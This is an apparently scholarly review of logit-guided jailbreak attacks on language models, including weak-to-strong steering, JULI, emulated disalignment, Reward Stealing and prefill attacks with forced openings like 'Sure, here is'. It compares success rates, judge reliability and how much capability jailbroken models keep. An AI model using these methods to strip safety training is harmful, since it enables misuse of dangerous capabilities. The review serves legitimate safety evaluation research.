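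Some models can write the first few steps of an answer and then refuse to continue. In *Make Them Spill the Beans!*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) steered models by forcing less likely tokens at chosen points, and they had to intervene again when a model stopped in this way. On average, they needed about three interventions to get a complete answer of over 200 tokens.

JULI, the attack that replaces the guide pair with one small network, shows a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues compared the target's predictions before and after the network's correction, over replies to 100 requests. The predictions barely changed at most positions but changed a great deal at a few. In the one reply they plotted token by token, the large changes usually fell at the starts of sentences. One reply is weak evidence for where the large changes fall, and the earlier attack by Zhang, Shen and colleagues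 cannot confirm it because it was designed to intervene at the starts of sentences. The location is still plausible, because grammar limits the choice of words in the middle of a sentence, while a new sentence can change the reply's direction, including back to a refusal.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs*, found the same scattered peaks in two newer models, GLM-5 and Qwen3-32B. Like the JULI measurements, these record what an attack changed, which may not exactly match what safety training had changed. A test on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave more direct evidence of how few corrections suffice. Replies to 100 requests averaged 3.96 out of 5 for harmfulness with corrections at every position, and 3.58 with corrections at only 5.25% of positions, or about four tokens in an 80-token reply. The Info Score fell further, from 2.81 to 2.27, so the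 other corrections had contributed something.

The selective version always acted on the opening, then intervened later only where a separate model classified the reply as not yet harmful. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the opening from the effect of later corrections. Wang, Li and colleagues say that existing findings do not establish that a fixed opening window is enough for every reply.

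A made-up example shows why a few later points in a reply can matter so much. Suppose the target model can refuse at three points: the opening and the starts of two later sentences. Without guidance, it answers rather than refuses 5% of the time at the opening and 60% of the time at each later point.

| Intervention | Opening | Second point | Third point | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 60% | 60% | 1.8% |
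| Force the opening only | 100% | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Guide corrects all three | 95% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

In every row, the target chooses all the other tokens by itself. An attacker doesn't need to locate the three points in advance, because a guide pair's correction vanishes wherever its two models make the same predictions. Zhao and colleagues describe their attack as an automated variant of supplying the start of a reply, in which the guides' influence fades as the answer proceeds.

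### What one forced word achieves

Zhao and colleagues cite a success rate of only 33% on Llama 2 as evidence that forcing a reply to begin with "Sure" is not enough to determine the rest of it. That figure comes from *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which tested a community-made variant of Llama 2 rather than Meta's own chat model. The attack also replaced negative words later in the reply, so the result does not isolate the effect of the first word.

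The same experiment covered three other models and a slightly longer opening, with the word replacement active throughout.

| Model | "Sure" | "Sure, here is" |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| Marcoroni 7B | 83.1% | 88.7% |
| ChatGLM2 6B | 56.0% | 86.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, community variant | 33.3% | 68.7% |

Llama 2's 33% is the lowest of the four results, and adding "here is" after "Sure" doubled it. These rates count replies that a language model classified as harmful. Under phrase matching, "Sure" alone scored 79.4% on the Llama 2 variant, so many of its replies avoided the usual words of refusal without giving a harmful answer. Ratnakar and Vats (2026) note in *The Geometry of Refusal* that a reply can begin with "Sure" and go on to explain why the request is illegal. Unlike "Sure", which only sets a friendly tone, "here is" commits the model to producing something.

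Evidence from newer models also supports this. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, supplied different kinds of opening to recent open-weight models. Across six large models, a general offer of help succeeded for 19.6% of requests on average, and an offer that named the subject succeeded for 47.1%. These rates are not comparable with those from 2023, because the requests were mostly about weapons of mass destruction, two judges had to agree, and each kind of opening had five attempts. Within the study, though, the content of the opening made a large difference, which favours a guide over a fixed phrase, since a guide chooses each token based on the request and what the target has written so far.

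### Models that may decide elsewhere

Most of these measurements concern models that answer immediately. Reasoning models first write out a chain of thought, and their decision to refuse may depend on it. Struppek and colleagues tested 23 general kinds of opening on GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. When they supplied the start of its reasoning, at least one kind worked for only 25% of requests. The model usually reasoned briefly that the request was disallowed, then refused. When they left the reasoning empty and supplied the start of the final answer, the figure was at least 99%. The model's resistance evidently came from its reasoning, and its final answer was as easy to redirect as those of older models. Even the reasoning did not fully protect it, since an opening tailored to this model succeeded 92.2% of the time.

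Reasoning can also weaken a refusal. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's internal activity how likely it was to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate rose early in the reasoning about a harmful request and stayed high for most of it, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Two of the poorly aligned models refused more often when the researchers cut their reasoning short, the opposite of what happened with GPT-OSS. Whether reasoning protects a model seems to depend on how its developer trained it.

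The evidence on guide attacks does not show that changing a few tokens of the answer would overturn a refusal that the model had already reached by reasoning. Zhao and colleagues made their position-by-position measurements on Llama 2, which doesn't reason before answering, and Wang, Li and colleagues excluded replies with hidden reasoning from their attack.

Models also differ in how early they separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Ratnakar and Vats found that Llama 3.1 handled the two almost identically through 95% of its layers, the successive stages of computation behind each token. Qwen 2.5 began to separate them about 40% of the way through. They steered both models with a logit correction and a forced "Sure". At the strongest correction, Qwen answered 68.5% of requests and the Llama models answered over 96%. With a weaker correction on a different set of requests, Qwen answered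 90% and Llama 95%, so Qwen's earlier separation did not give it a consistent advantage.

A model can also detect harm without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signs of a harmful reply become clearer as the reply gets longer. These signs are barely visible at the tokens the model is writing, but they appear when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn. Shallow alignment therefore concerns which token the model produces next, and the model may still be able to detect the harm.

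How shallow safety training is can depend on the training method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), changing the order of training raised a measure of how strongly models suppress unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. The reasoning-based training in *SAVeR²* (2026) kept the divergence from the base model high throughout replies to harmful requests. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the model to assess the conversation before it answers, and the divergence then peaks around the token that states the verdict and fades afterwards. The decision is still made within a small part of the reply, but a guide that corrected only the usual opening words of a refusal would miss it.

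## Results when every logit is visible

Researchers have mostly tested guide attacks on open-weight models. An API gives at most the same access, and usually much less, so a result on open weights is an upper bound on what the same attack with the same guide could do to the same model behind an API. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) also notes that attacks of this kind depend on exposed probabilities and may weaken when an API hides them. The bound applies only to the attack and model tested. A low success rate may only mean that the guide was poor, and a high rate on one model is weak evidence about a model with different safety training.

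### The original experiments

Zhao and colleagues released weak-to-strong jailbreaking in early 2024 and presented it at a major machine learning conference in 2025. Their main targets were Meta's Llama 2 chat models from 2023, so the results are partly out of date. In each model family, the guide pair was a 7-billion-parameter chat model before and after retraining. They tested the attack on AdvBench, which has 520 harmful instructions, and MaliciousInstruct, which has 100 harmful questions. They measured success by checking replies for refusal phrases, and GPT-4 also graded a sample of replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

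Without an attack, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 0.2% of the AdvBench requests. With the retrained guide, it answered 99.2%, and its average grade rose from 1.00 to 4.07. With a smaller guide of 1.3 billion parameters, it answered 74.0%, although the guide pair had less than 4% as many parameters as the target.

Using the untuned 7-billion-parameter base model as the unsafe guide gave only 35.7%. That figure may be too low. The average grade in this condition was 3.36, but if every reply counted as a refusal had received a 1, the average would have been at most 2.4, even with full marks for all the others. Either the phrase matching counted many harmful replies as refusals, perhaps because they contained an apology or a warning, or the grades do not represent the full set of replies.

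The weak-to-strong attack did better than every method the researchers compared it with. Trying many temperatures and keeping the most harmful reply succeeded for 80.3% of requests, but with an average grade of only 1.75. GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, reached 56.2%. However, the researchers optimised the string on two Vicuna models and then reused it on Llama 2, which makes the comparison less fair. Weak-to-strong also worked when the target had a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation. Its success rates stayed between 96.5% and 100%, whereas the temperature attack's inventors had reported no success with a system prompt.

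The guide alone, a retrained 7-billion-parameter model, answered 96.5% of the AdvBench requests, so anyone who has it can already get an answer to almost all of them. The large target improved the quality of the answers, raising the average grade from 3.47 to 4.07. The steered model's AdvBench replies scored about 0.16 against the guide's on BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, so the steered model was not just copying its guide.

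Zhao and colleagues also report success rates above 99% on Vicuna, InternLM and Baichuan models, but these models had little safety training to undo. Without any attack, they answered 85.0%, 92.1% and 67.7% of the requests, as measured by the same phrase matching. The strong evidence from the main experiments therefore comes from the two Llama 2 targets. In a later test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the attack used an 8-billion-parameter guide and succeeded on over 95% of the MaliciousInstruct questions.

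### Later retests

Other groups have since used weak-to-strong as a baseline for their own attacks, and most of the results they report for it are lower. The table's results are for AdvBench requests, except those for GPT-OSS 120B, which used requests from two other collections. An arrow shows the change from the unattacked model.

| Study | Method | Target | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
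| Zhao and colleagues | Weak-to-strong, retrained 7B guide | Llama 2 70B | Phrase matching | 0.2% → 99.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Weak-to-strong, base 7B guide | Llama 2 70B | Phrase matching | 0.2% → 35.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Weak-to-strong, 1B guide | Llama 3 8B | Info Score (up to 5) | 0.39 → 1.26 |
| Wang and colleagues | Emulated disalignment | Llama 3 8B | Info Score (up to 5) | 0.39 → 3.02 |
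| Wang and colleagues | JULI, all logprobs but no weights | Llama 3 8B | Info Score (up to 5) | 0.39 → 3.05 |
| Qian and colleagues | Weak-to-strong | Llama 3.1 70B | Phrase matching | 82.7% |
| Qian and colleagues | Weak-to-strong | Qwen2.5 14B | Phrase matching | 18.8% |
| Qian and colleagues | Weak-to-strong | Gemma 2 27B | Phrase matching | 5.7% |
| Qian and colleagues | Reward Stealing | The same three, in order | Phrase matching | 86.2%, 48.5%, 26.5% |
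| Lu and colleagues | Weak-to-strong; multiplication; addition | GPT-OSS 120B | Classifier | Below 30% |
| Lu and colleagues | Hybrid rule | GPT-OSS 120B | Classifier | Equal to the unsafe guide's own rate |

All the retests come from papers that propose a rival method, so the researchers had little reason to seek the best results from an older one. Wang and colleagues ran weak-to-strong with the default settings of its published code. Qian and colleagues adjusted its strength for each target, but they were trying to balance success against fluency, so a higher success rate may have been possible. The low figures may therefore understate what the attack can achieve.

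### Targets differ, and so do guides

Qian and colleagues used the same method and judge throughout, but the weak-to-strong attack's success rate ranged from 82.7% on Llama 3.1 to 5.7% on Gemma 2. Much of this difference seems to come from the target models, because GCG, which needs no guide, also did far better on Llama 3.1 (64.4%) than on Qwen2.5 14B (19.1%) or Gemma 2 (8.9%). Size doesn't explain the pattern, since Llama 3.1 was the largest of the three models and the easiest to attack.

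The success rate also depends on which requests are used. On HarmBench, another collection of disallowed requests, weak-to-strong succeeded for 43.0% of requests to Qwen2.5 14B, more than twice its rate on AdvBench. It succeeded for only 8.5% of HarmBench requests to Gemma 2, whose score was also low on AdvBench.

The effect of the guide's quality is harder to isolate. Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that a retrained guide is much better than a base model and that a larger guide is better than a smaller one. Size may partly explain the poor result that Wang and colleagues got with a pair of 1-billion-parameter guides. Their stricter judge can't fully explain it, because they also graded the replies using the instructions that Zhao and colleagues had given to GPT-4, though with a smaller grader, and the steered Llama 3 8B averaged only 2.38.

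A retrained guide isn't always the better choice. Qian and colleagues also steered each target with the difference between a small chat model and its base version. This method did slightly worse than weak-to-strong on Llama 3.1 70B, at 77.9%, but on Gemma 2 it reached 15.8%, nearly three times the rate of the retrained guide. Retraining changes a model in ways unrelated to refusals, and these changes become part of the correction.

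### When the combination rule decides the result

Results on GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, show that a good guide can fail because of how the software applies its correction. Lu and colleagues steered the model with a pair of 20-billion-parameter models from the same family. They tested it on 200 requests from HarmBench and 200 from StrongREJECT, a similar collection, and used a classifier to identify harmful replies. The rate of harmful replies stayed below 30% when they multiplied by the guides' ratio, added the guides' difference, or used weak-to-strong at any of three strengths. The hybrid rule, which multiplies to lower a token's probability but adds to raise it, matched the rate of the unsafe guide running alone. Two other automated judges also scored the hybrid rule above weak-to-strong.

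Weak-to-strong may have failed because their version corrected only the first stretch of each reply, when a reasoning model may still be thinking and not yet giving its final answer. But the multiplication rule corrected every token and also failed. The multiplication and hybrid rules treat tokens that the unsafe guide rates lower than the safe guide does identically, apart from rescaling. The hybrid's advantage must therefore come from tokens that the unsafe guide rates higher, where multiplication can turn a rare and irrelevant token into a likely one.

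The low scores of the earlier rules do not prove that GPT-OSS is robust. Struppek and colleagues got past its refusals for almost every request by skipping its reasoning and supplying the start of the answer, though they used different requests and judges. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which answers without reasoning first, the hybrid rule was competitive with the earlier rules but had no advantage comparable to the one it had on GPT-OSS.

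The attack matched the guide's success rate, so it answered no larger a share of requests than the guide could have answered alone. Its usefulness to an attacker depends on whether the large model's answers are better than the guide's, which Lu and colleagues tested most directly with mathematics problems.

### What the judges counted as success

Much of the remaining spread comes from differences between the judges. Wang and colleagues rated 120 replies by hand, half produced without an attack and half with JULI. The human ratings averaged 1.48, while the Info Score averaged 1.88 on the same replies and the older GPT-4-style grade averaged 2.88.

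Part of that last gap comes from the scales, since the older grade gives a refusal 1 while the human scale starts at 0. Stretching the older grade to run from 0 to 5 lowers its average to about 2.35, still well above the human figure. The older grade still ranked the replies in much the same order as the human raters did. Its correlation with their ratings was 0.81, compared with 0.82 for the Info Score and 0.88 between the two people. It is therefore reasonable for ranking attacks, but its high marks exaggerate how much harmful content they produce. A third judge, a reward model that several of these studies also use, had a correlation of only 0.46 with the human ratings.

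Zhao and colleagues also checked their judges against people. They showed crowdworkers 100 replies from the steered 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and for every reply the workers agreed with the phrase matching on whether the attack had succeeded. But the attack succeeded on nearly every question in that set, so a judge that called every reply a success would have agreed almost as often. The workers also rated how harmful the replies were, and the correlation between their ratings and GPT-4's grades was only 0.47.

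The tables in Qian and colleagues' paper show that phrase matching can overstate an attack's success. By that measure, weak-to-strong succeeded for 82.7% of requests to Llama 3.1 70B, yet the average grade over all replies was 1.95 out of 5. If the refusals each received a 1, the successful replies averaged about 2.1. Under the grading instructions, a 2 means a restrained reply that offers a warning or general information. Most of the successful replies probably avoided the usual refusal phrases without giving much harmful information.

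The same calculation weakens the case for the paper's own method, Reward Stealing. Its 48.5% on Qwen2.5 14B and 26.5% on Gemma 2 correspond to average grades of about 1.5 and 1.6 for the successful replies. On those two models the attack often suppressed the wording of a refusal but rarely produced the harmful answer. Its result on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 is more serious, because successful replies averaged about 3.4.

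### Fluent replies and broken ones

A reply can also avoid every refusal phrase because it is nonsense. Qian and colleagues checked for this using perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a separate language model to predict. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Random fragments score far higher than ordinary prose.

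On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, weak-to-strong and Reward Stealing had similar success rates, 82.1% and 85.2%. But successful replies from weak-to-strong had a perplexity of 838, compared with 19 for Reward Stealing. One published weak-to-strong reply, which phrase matching would count as a success, was a jumble of fragments in several languages.

Broken text doesn't explain every weak result. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the replies from weak-to-strong were readable, with a perplexity of 25, close to Reward Stealing's 22, but they were mostly unhelpful and earned low grades.

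Strengthening an attack often makes the text worse. As Qian and colleagues raised the strength of their own attack on Qwen2.5 14B, the harmfulness score from a reward model rose from 0.32 to 1.89, while perplexity rose from 8 to 33. Overcoming a strong tendency to refuse takes a large correction, which also disturbs tokens unrelated to refusal. This may be why attacks on resistant models so often produce replies that count as successes but contain little of use.

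### Attacks without a guide pair

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of JULI's small network with every logprob visible. The first builds the network's outer layers from the target's own weights. The second fills them with random numbers that it adjusts without any data, so it needs only the target's logprobs. An API never supplies the weights, so the second version is the relevant upper bound for an attack through an API.

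With access to the weights, JULI had an Info Score between 3.44 and 3.73 on four small models that had only their ordinary safety training. Weak-to-strong scored between 0.44 and 2.62 on the same models. Without the weights but with every logprob available, JULI still reached 3.05 on Llama 3 8B and 3.20 on a small Qwen model, but only 2.18 on Llama 3 3B and 1.06 on Llama 2 7B. Losing the weights lowered JULI's score by more than two-thirds on Llama 2 7B but by very little on another model.

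The network also works less well against a model it wasn't trained on. A network trained on Llama 3 3B scored 1.00 against the 8-billion-parameter version, compared with 3.05 for one trained on that version itself. In the other direction, the score was 1.19 compared with 2.18. The transferred networks kept only about a quarter and a half, respectively, of the improvement over the unattacked model, though the researchers describe this as good transferability. Training on a smaller open-weight relative would therefore be a poor substitute for collecting logprobs from the target itself.

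JULI is also faster than the forced-token method of Zhang, Shen and colleagues, which scored 2.25 on Llama 3 8B but took about 100 seconds per reply. JULI took less than a second.

Qian and colleagues used the same reward model, learned from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for Reward Stealing against every target. Preparing the reward model took about 14 minutes on a single graphics card, and each request took 4.4 seconds. On Qwen3 14B, a reasoning model, Reward Stealing succeeded for 54.5% of the HarmBench requests and weak-to-strong for 45.0%. Their average grades were 1.94 and 1.45 respectively, so here too the success rates overstate the harm.

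The paper's explanation for this breadth is that different developers' safety training shares features that a single reward can capture. On the open-weight targets, the success rates fit that explanation better than the grades do. Successful replies to AdvBench requests were substantially harmful only on the model the reward came from, and moderately harmful on its larger relative. Those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model available only through an API, were at least as harmful, so the reward carried over to one other developer's model. But if it had transferred fully, it should have done better on Qwen and Gemma.

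### Reversing a model's safety training

Emulated disalignment starts from a base model and pushes it away from its own safety-trained version. Zhou and colleagues tested it on four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, using harmful and ordinary queries from three collections. They judged the replies with two moderation tools and compared them with replies from the same base models instructed to behave maliciously. For Llama 2, the average share of harmful replies rose from 21.3% under that instruction to 37.0% with emulated disalignment. The share doubled for only one pair, Alpaca and its safety-trained version, and rose by between 64% and 76% for the other three. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless state in the paper's summary that the method doubles the harmfulness of base models.

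These rates measure how often a model gives harmful replies to ordinary queries, which is different from what the success rates of the other attacks measure. In one collection, the share of harmful replies rose from 8.0% to 22.7% for Llama 2, according to OpenAI's moderation tool. When asked why turkey became the traditional Thanksgiving food, the steered model replied with a tirade against Americans and their ancestors, which both tools flagged. A model can become much more abusive in this way without giving any more help with a crime.

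The paper claims that safer models become more harmful when their safety training is reversed. The formula makes this plausible, because the reversal goes further when the training changed the model more. Suppose a base model opens with "Sorry" 20% of the time and "Sure" 80% of the time. If mild safety training raises "Sorry" to 50%, applying that change to the base model in reverse at full strength lowers "Sorry" to 5.9%. If stronger training had raised it to 90%, the reversal would lower it to 0.7%.

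To test the claim, Zhou and colleagues gave one base model seven different amounts of safety training and reversed each result. Safer versions generally became more harmful when reversed, and reversal worked better than directly training the base model to be harmful. The exception was the most strongly trained version, whose reversed form tended to give brief replies with little room for harm. Direct training did much better in that case. The scoring also favours the claim, because the reward model used as the judge was trained on the same human preferences that had been used to make the models safe. The formula therefore partly guarantees a low score after reversal.

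Evidence from ready-made models is mixed. Three of the four families share a vocabulary, so the researchers could combine any base model from those three with any safety-trained one. The chat version of Llama 2, which Meta explicitly optimised for safety, gave the highest harmful rate with two of the base models and nearly the highest with the third. But its lead over Vicuna, which had less deliberate safety training, was at most 3.4 percentage points.

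In the retest by Wang and colleagues, emulated disalignment worked well on Llama 3 8B and slightly outscored both versions of JULI on the MaliciousInstruct questions. On the small Qwen model it backfired, lowering the Info Score from 2.14 without the attack to 0.60. Too strong a reversal can cause this kind of failure. Zhou and colleagues found that as they strengthened the reversal, harmfulness first rose and then fell, as the replies became repetitive and finally turned into strings of symbols.

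They conclude that developers should reconsider releasing powerful models openly, even after safety training. The risk they describe is greatest when a developer publishes both a base model and its safety-trained version.

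## Whether the steered model keeps its abilities

The attacker already has the unsafe guide, so steering the large model adds cost but little danger unless the steered model's answers are better than the guide's. The threat therefore depends on how much of its ability the large model keeps when steered. An attack success rate cannot measure this, because it counts wrong answers the same as right ones.

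### Measuring ability with known answers

A jailbroken model's answers on dangerous subjects are hard to judge because it takes an expert to tell whether the instructions would work, and without an unrestricted version of the same model there is nothing to compare them with. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. In one version, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to refuse mathematics, and it then refused 95.5% of problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They applied eight jailbreaks to these models and checked whether the answers were correct.

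The jailbreak tax is the share of the original ability that the jailbroken model has lost:

tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / baseline accuracy

The baseline is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse. Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions the model answered, so refusals lower the success rate but do not count as wrong answers in the tax. Suppose a model originally solves 80 of 100 problems. After a jailbreak it answers 90 of them and gets 54 right, an accuracy of 60%. The tax is (80 − 60)/80, or 25%.

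The attacks reduced the model's abilities by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%, and attacks with similar success rates could cause very different losses. The largest loss came from an attack in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request. Retraining the model to answer again caused almost no loss, so the refusal training itself had done little damage.

To test a developer's own safety training, the researchers also reworded school problems to mention bombs or drugs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. Jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by up to 26% compared with versions of the problems about unicorns and potions. None of the eight jailbreaks used a guide model.

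### A guide attack on a model that refuses mathematics

Lu and colleagues applied this method to guide attacks. They attacked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that Nikolić and colleagues had trained to refuse mathematics. The "unsafe" guide was the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which answers mathematics questions normally, and the "safe" guide was a copy trained to refuse them. They used 300 problems from GSM8K and 300 from each of three difficulty levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The table shows the share of all problems solved, with a range for weak-to-strong because the researchers ran that attack at three strengths.

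| Test | Guide alone | Weak-to-strong | Multiplication | Hybrid rule | Unrestricted 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85% | 81–86% | 86% | 88% | 89% |
| MATH level 1 | 61% | 69–72% | 73% | 79% | 70% |
| MATH level 3 | 37% | 46–51% | 56% | 55% | 52% |
| MATH level 5 | 10% | 11–15% | 26% | 19% | 22% |

The GSM8K results are very weak evidence that the steered model keeps its abilities, though they look impressive. The guide alone scores only four points below the unrestricted target, so a method that merely copied the guide's answers would have a tax of only 4.5%. With 300 problems, each score also has a margin of error of about four points.

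The hardest MATH problems are a better test, because a steered model that only copied the guide would show a tax of 55% on them. With either the multiplication or the hybrid rule, the steered model solved at least about twice as many of these problems as the guide, so the large model must have contributed ability that the guide lacks. Weak-to-strong, which corrected only the first part of each reply, did clearly better than the guide on the two easier levels but was barely distinguishable from it on the hardest.

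The addition rule shows why the tax and the success rate should be measured separately. It solved only 58% of the GSM8K problems, far fewer than the guide alone, but its tax was 6%. It often failed to overcome the refusal, but the answers it did get were nearly as good as the unrestricted model's.

### Why some taxes are negative

On the hardest level, the tax is −8% for the hybrid rule and −41% for multiplication, meaning that the steered model scored higher in mathematics than the unrestricted model. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a selection effect. Under the hybrid rule, the steered model gave a final answer to 80% of these problems, and the ones it left out were probably harder than average. It solved 19% of all the problems, or about 24% of those it answered. The tax compares that 24% with the unrestricted model's 22%, which covers every problem.

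Some of the missing answers were unfinished solutions rather than refusals. The researchers limited replies to 1,000 tokens and counted a solution that ran past the limit as no answer. This removes problems with long solutions from the steered model's score, while the unrestricted model's unfinished solutions would still count against it.

Selection cannot explain every negative tax. On the easiest MATH level, the hybrid rule solved 79% of all the problems, nine points more than the unrestricted model. The unrestricted model's score may have been too low. Lu and colleagues measured 70%, 52% and 22% on the three levels, while Nikolić and colleagues measured 90.1%, 77.1% and 44.5% for the same model. The token limit is a likely cause, though Lu and colleagues also ran the model in a compressed form. The comparison between steered and unrestricted models is still informative, since both had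 the same limit, but it does not test whether steering preserves the ability to complete long solutions.

The experiment was also unusually favourable to the attack. The same researchers had trained the large and small models to refuse the same subject, so the guide pair closely matched the change it had to undo. A developer's safety training is broader, and an attacker's guide pair can only approximate it. The unsafe guide was an intact, commercial-quality model, whereas real attacks often use one that retraining has somewhat damaged.

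### Which abilities carry over

Earlier work on the same arithmetic suggests that steering preserves factual knowledge better than reasoning. Mitchell and colleagues found that enlarging the model that supplies the original training mainly improves factual accuracy, while enlarging the one that supplies the fine-tuning mainly improves helpfulness. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks in their proxy-tuning experiments, which compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, steered by small tuned guides, with a fully tuned model of the same size.

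| Task | Small tuned guide | Steered 70B model | Fully tuned 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 55.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| School mathematics, general chat training | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Data-science programming | 53.6% | 50.6% | 67.6% |

The steered model matched the fully tuned one on trivia, gained about a third of the possible improvement in mathematics, and did worse than its own guide at programming. Jailbreaking is easier than proxy-tuning because the target model can already converse and solve problems, so the guides only have to overcome its refusals.

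Other kinds of jailbreak also tend to damage reasoning more than recall. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models using five sets of harmless biology questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. More capable models lost less accuracy, with an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. Nikolić and colleagues had compared Llama models of three sizes and did not find that larger models lost less.

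The type of attack may explain part of this disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hid the request in a cipher, which weaker models often failed to decode. A guide attack avoids this source of error because it leaves the request in plain language. It reduces ability when its corrections disturb useful tokens, and a more capable target would not necessarily prevent that. Zhu and colleagues did not test guide attacks, so their low figure for Opus 4.6 cannot be applied to them. Their results still give developers good reason not to rely on a jailbroken model being much less able.

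### What higher harm scores leave open

Zhao and colleagues had no reference answers for their harmful requests, so their evidence that the large model contributes something is indirect. On SALAD-Bench, a broad collection of disallowed requests, a reward model's harm score averaged 2.29 for the unsafe guide alone, 3.11 for the steered 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 3.32 for the steered 70-billion-parameter version. The scores rose in the same order on a second collection, as expected if larger targets gave fuller answers.

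The pattern was weaker for InternLM. The steered model's harm score was barely above the guide's on AdvBench (4.99 versus 4.89) and slightly below it on MaliciousInstruct (4.86 versus 4.93), although GPT-4 graded the steered model higher on both benchmarks. The strength of the correction may also explain some of the gains. Zhao and colleagues set it above 1 and suggest that this amplifies harmfulness. A reply can therefore score higher because it is more extreme, without being more competent.

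The steered 70-billion-parameter model's replies had low BLEU scores against the guide's, which rules out word-for-word copying. But their similarity in meaning was 0.79 on AdvBench and 0.86 on MaliciousInstruct, so the two models may often have said much the same thing in different words. Two replies from the guide to the same request would also differ in wording. Without scores for such pairs, the overlap figures can't show whether the steered model added any information.

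Neither kind of score checks whether the instructions would work. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, 2026) had a language model insert realistic mistakes into detailed answers to questions about chemical weapons, then graded the answers again. A rubric that counted expected technical terms gave a lower score for only 10.5% of the mistakes. A more careful method, in which a language model compared each part of the answer with reference answers, detected 50.9%.

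Correct answers also scored too low on the rubric. Harmless procedures from an expert-checked chemistry journal contained about 40% of the expected terms, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's versions contained 82%. The researchers had taken the terms from answers written by models, so text that resembled those answers scored higher. Zhao and colleagues used different graders, whose ability to catch technical errors is unknown. Their scores are reasonable evidence that steered replies look more harmful than the guide's, but weak evidence that the steered replies would be more useful to a criminal.

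### Whether mathematics can stand in for dangerous expertise

Mathematics is a good test for the narrow question of whether steering damages a model's reasoning. A single wrong step can spoil the result, as in complex technical work, and answers can be checked against a key, which dangerous subjects lack.

Mathematics results are weaker evidence of how dangerous the steered model would be. Small models have seen a lot of mathematics but may have learned little about a specialised, hazardous procedure. If both guides lack this knowledge equally, their predictions cancel out and the target can still draw on its own knowledge. But if retraining has taught the unsafe guide something false, the correction can introduce that error into the target's answer. The target may also lack the knowledge if its developer removed such material from the training data. A practical project also involves materials,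 equipment and failures that no written test covers.

Multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology are closer to the subject, but they mostly test recall. Nikolić and colleagues found that the unrestricted 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 69.5% on 1,000 such questions, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 79.2%. Even a perfect guide attack could therefore add at most about ten points to the small model's score.

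A direct test would measure what people can do with the model's help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes such a test. Non-experts draw up a plan with either a language model or a search engine. One group plans without the model on the first day and revises its work with it on the second, so the test can separate help with starting a plan from help with improving one. To isolate the danger added by steering, the comparison group would need access to an unsafe open-weight model as well as a search engine. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues ran such a test.

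### The comparison with open-weight models

The strongest unrestricted open-weight model that an attacker's hardware can run is often better than the guide. The guide has to be small enough to run cheaply and, for most methods, has to share the target's vocabulary.

Suppose the guide solves 30% of a set of tasks, the best unrestricted open-weight model solves 60%, and a steered API model solves 65%. The steered model beats the guide by 35 points, but it beats the open-weight model, which an attacker could use instead, by only 5. If a new open-weight model reaches 70%, an attacker has no reason to steer that API model. The attack becomes worthwhile again when a developer releases an API model that is well ahead of the open ones. Better open-weight models therefore reduce the danger that steering adds, although they are more dangerous themselves.

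Attackers can also combine models without bypassing any refusals. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, had a safety-trained model do the difficult but harmless part of a task and a weaker open-weight model do the rest. The task was to write working programs with a deliberate security flaw, and GPT-4 judged the results. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 succeeded at most 3.3% of the time alone and 42.7% with help from Claude 3 Opus. Mixtral rose only from 25.3% to 31.3%. But the smaller Mistral 7B, which started at almost the same level, rose from 24.3% to 49.7%, so models that do better alone don't always gain less from help.

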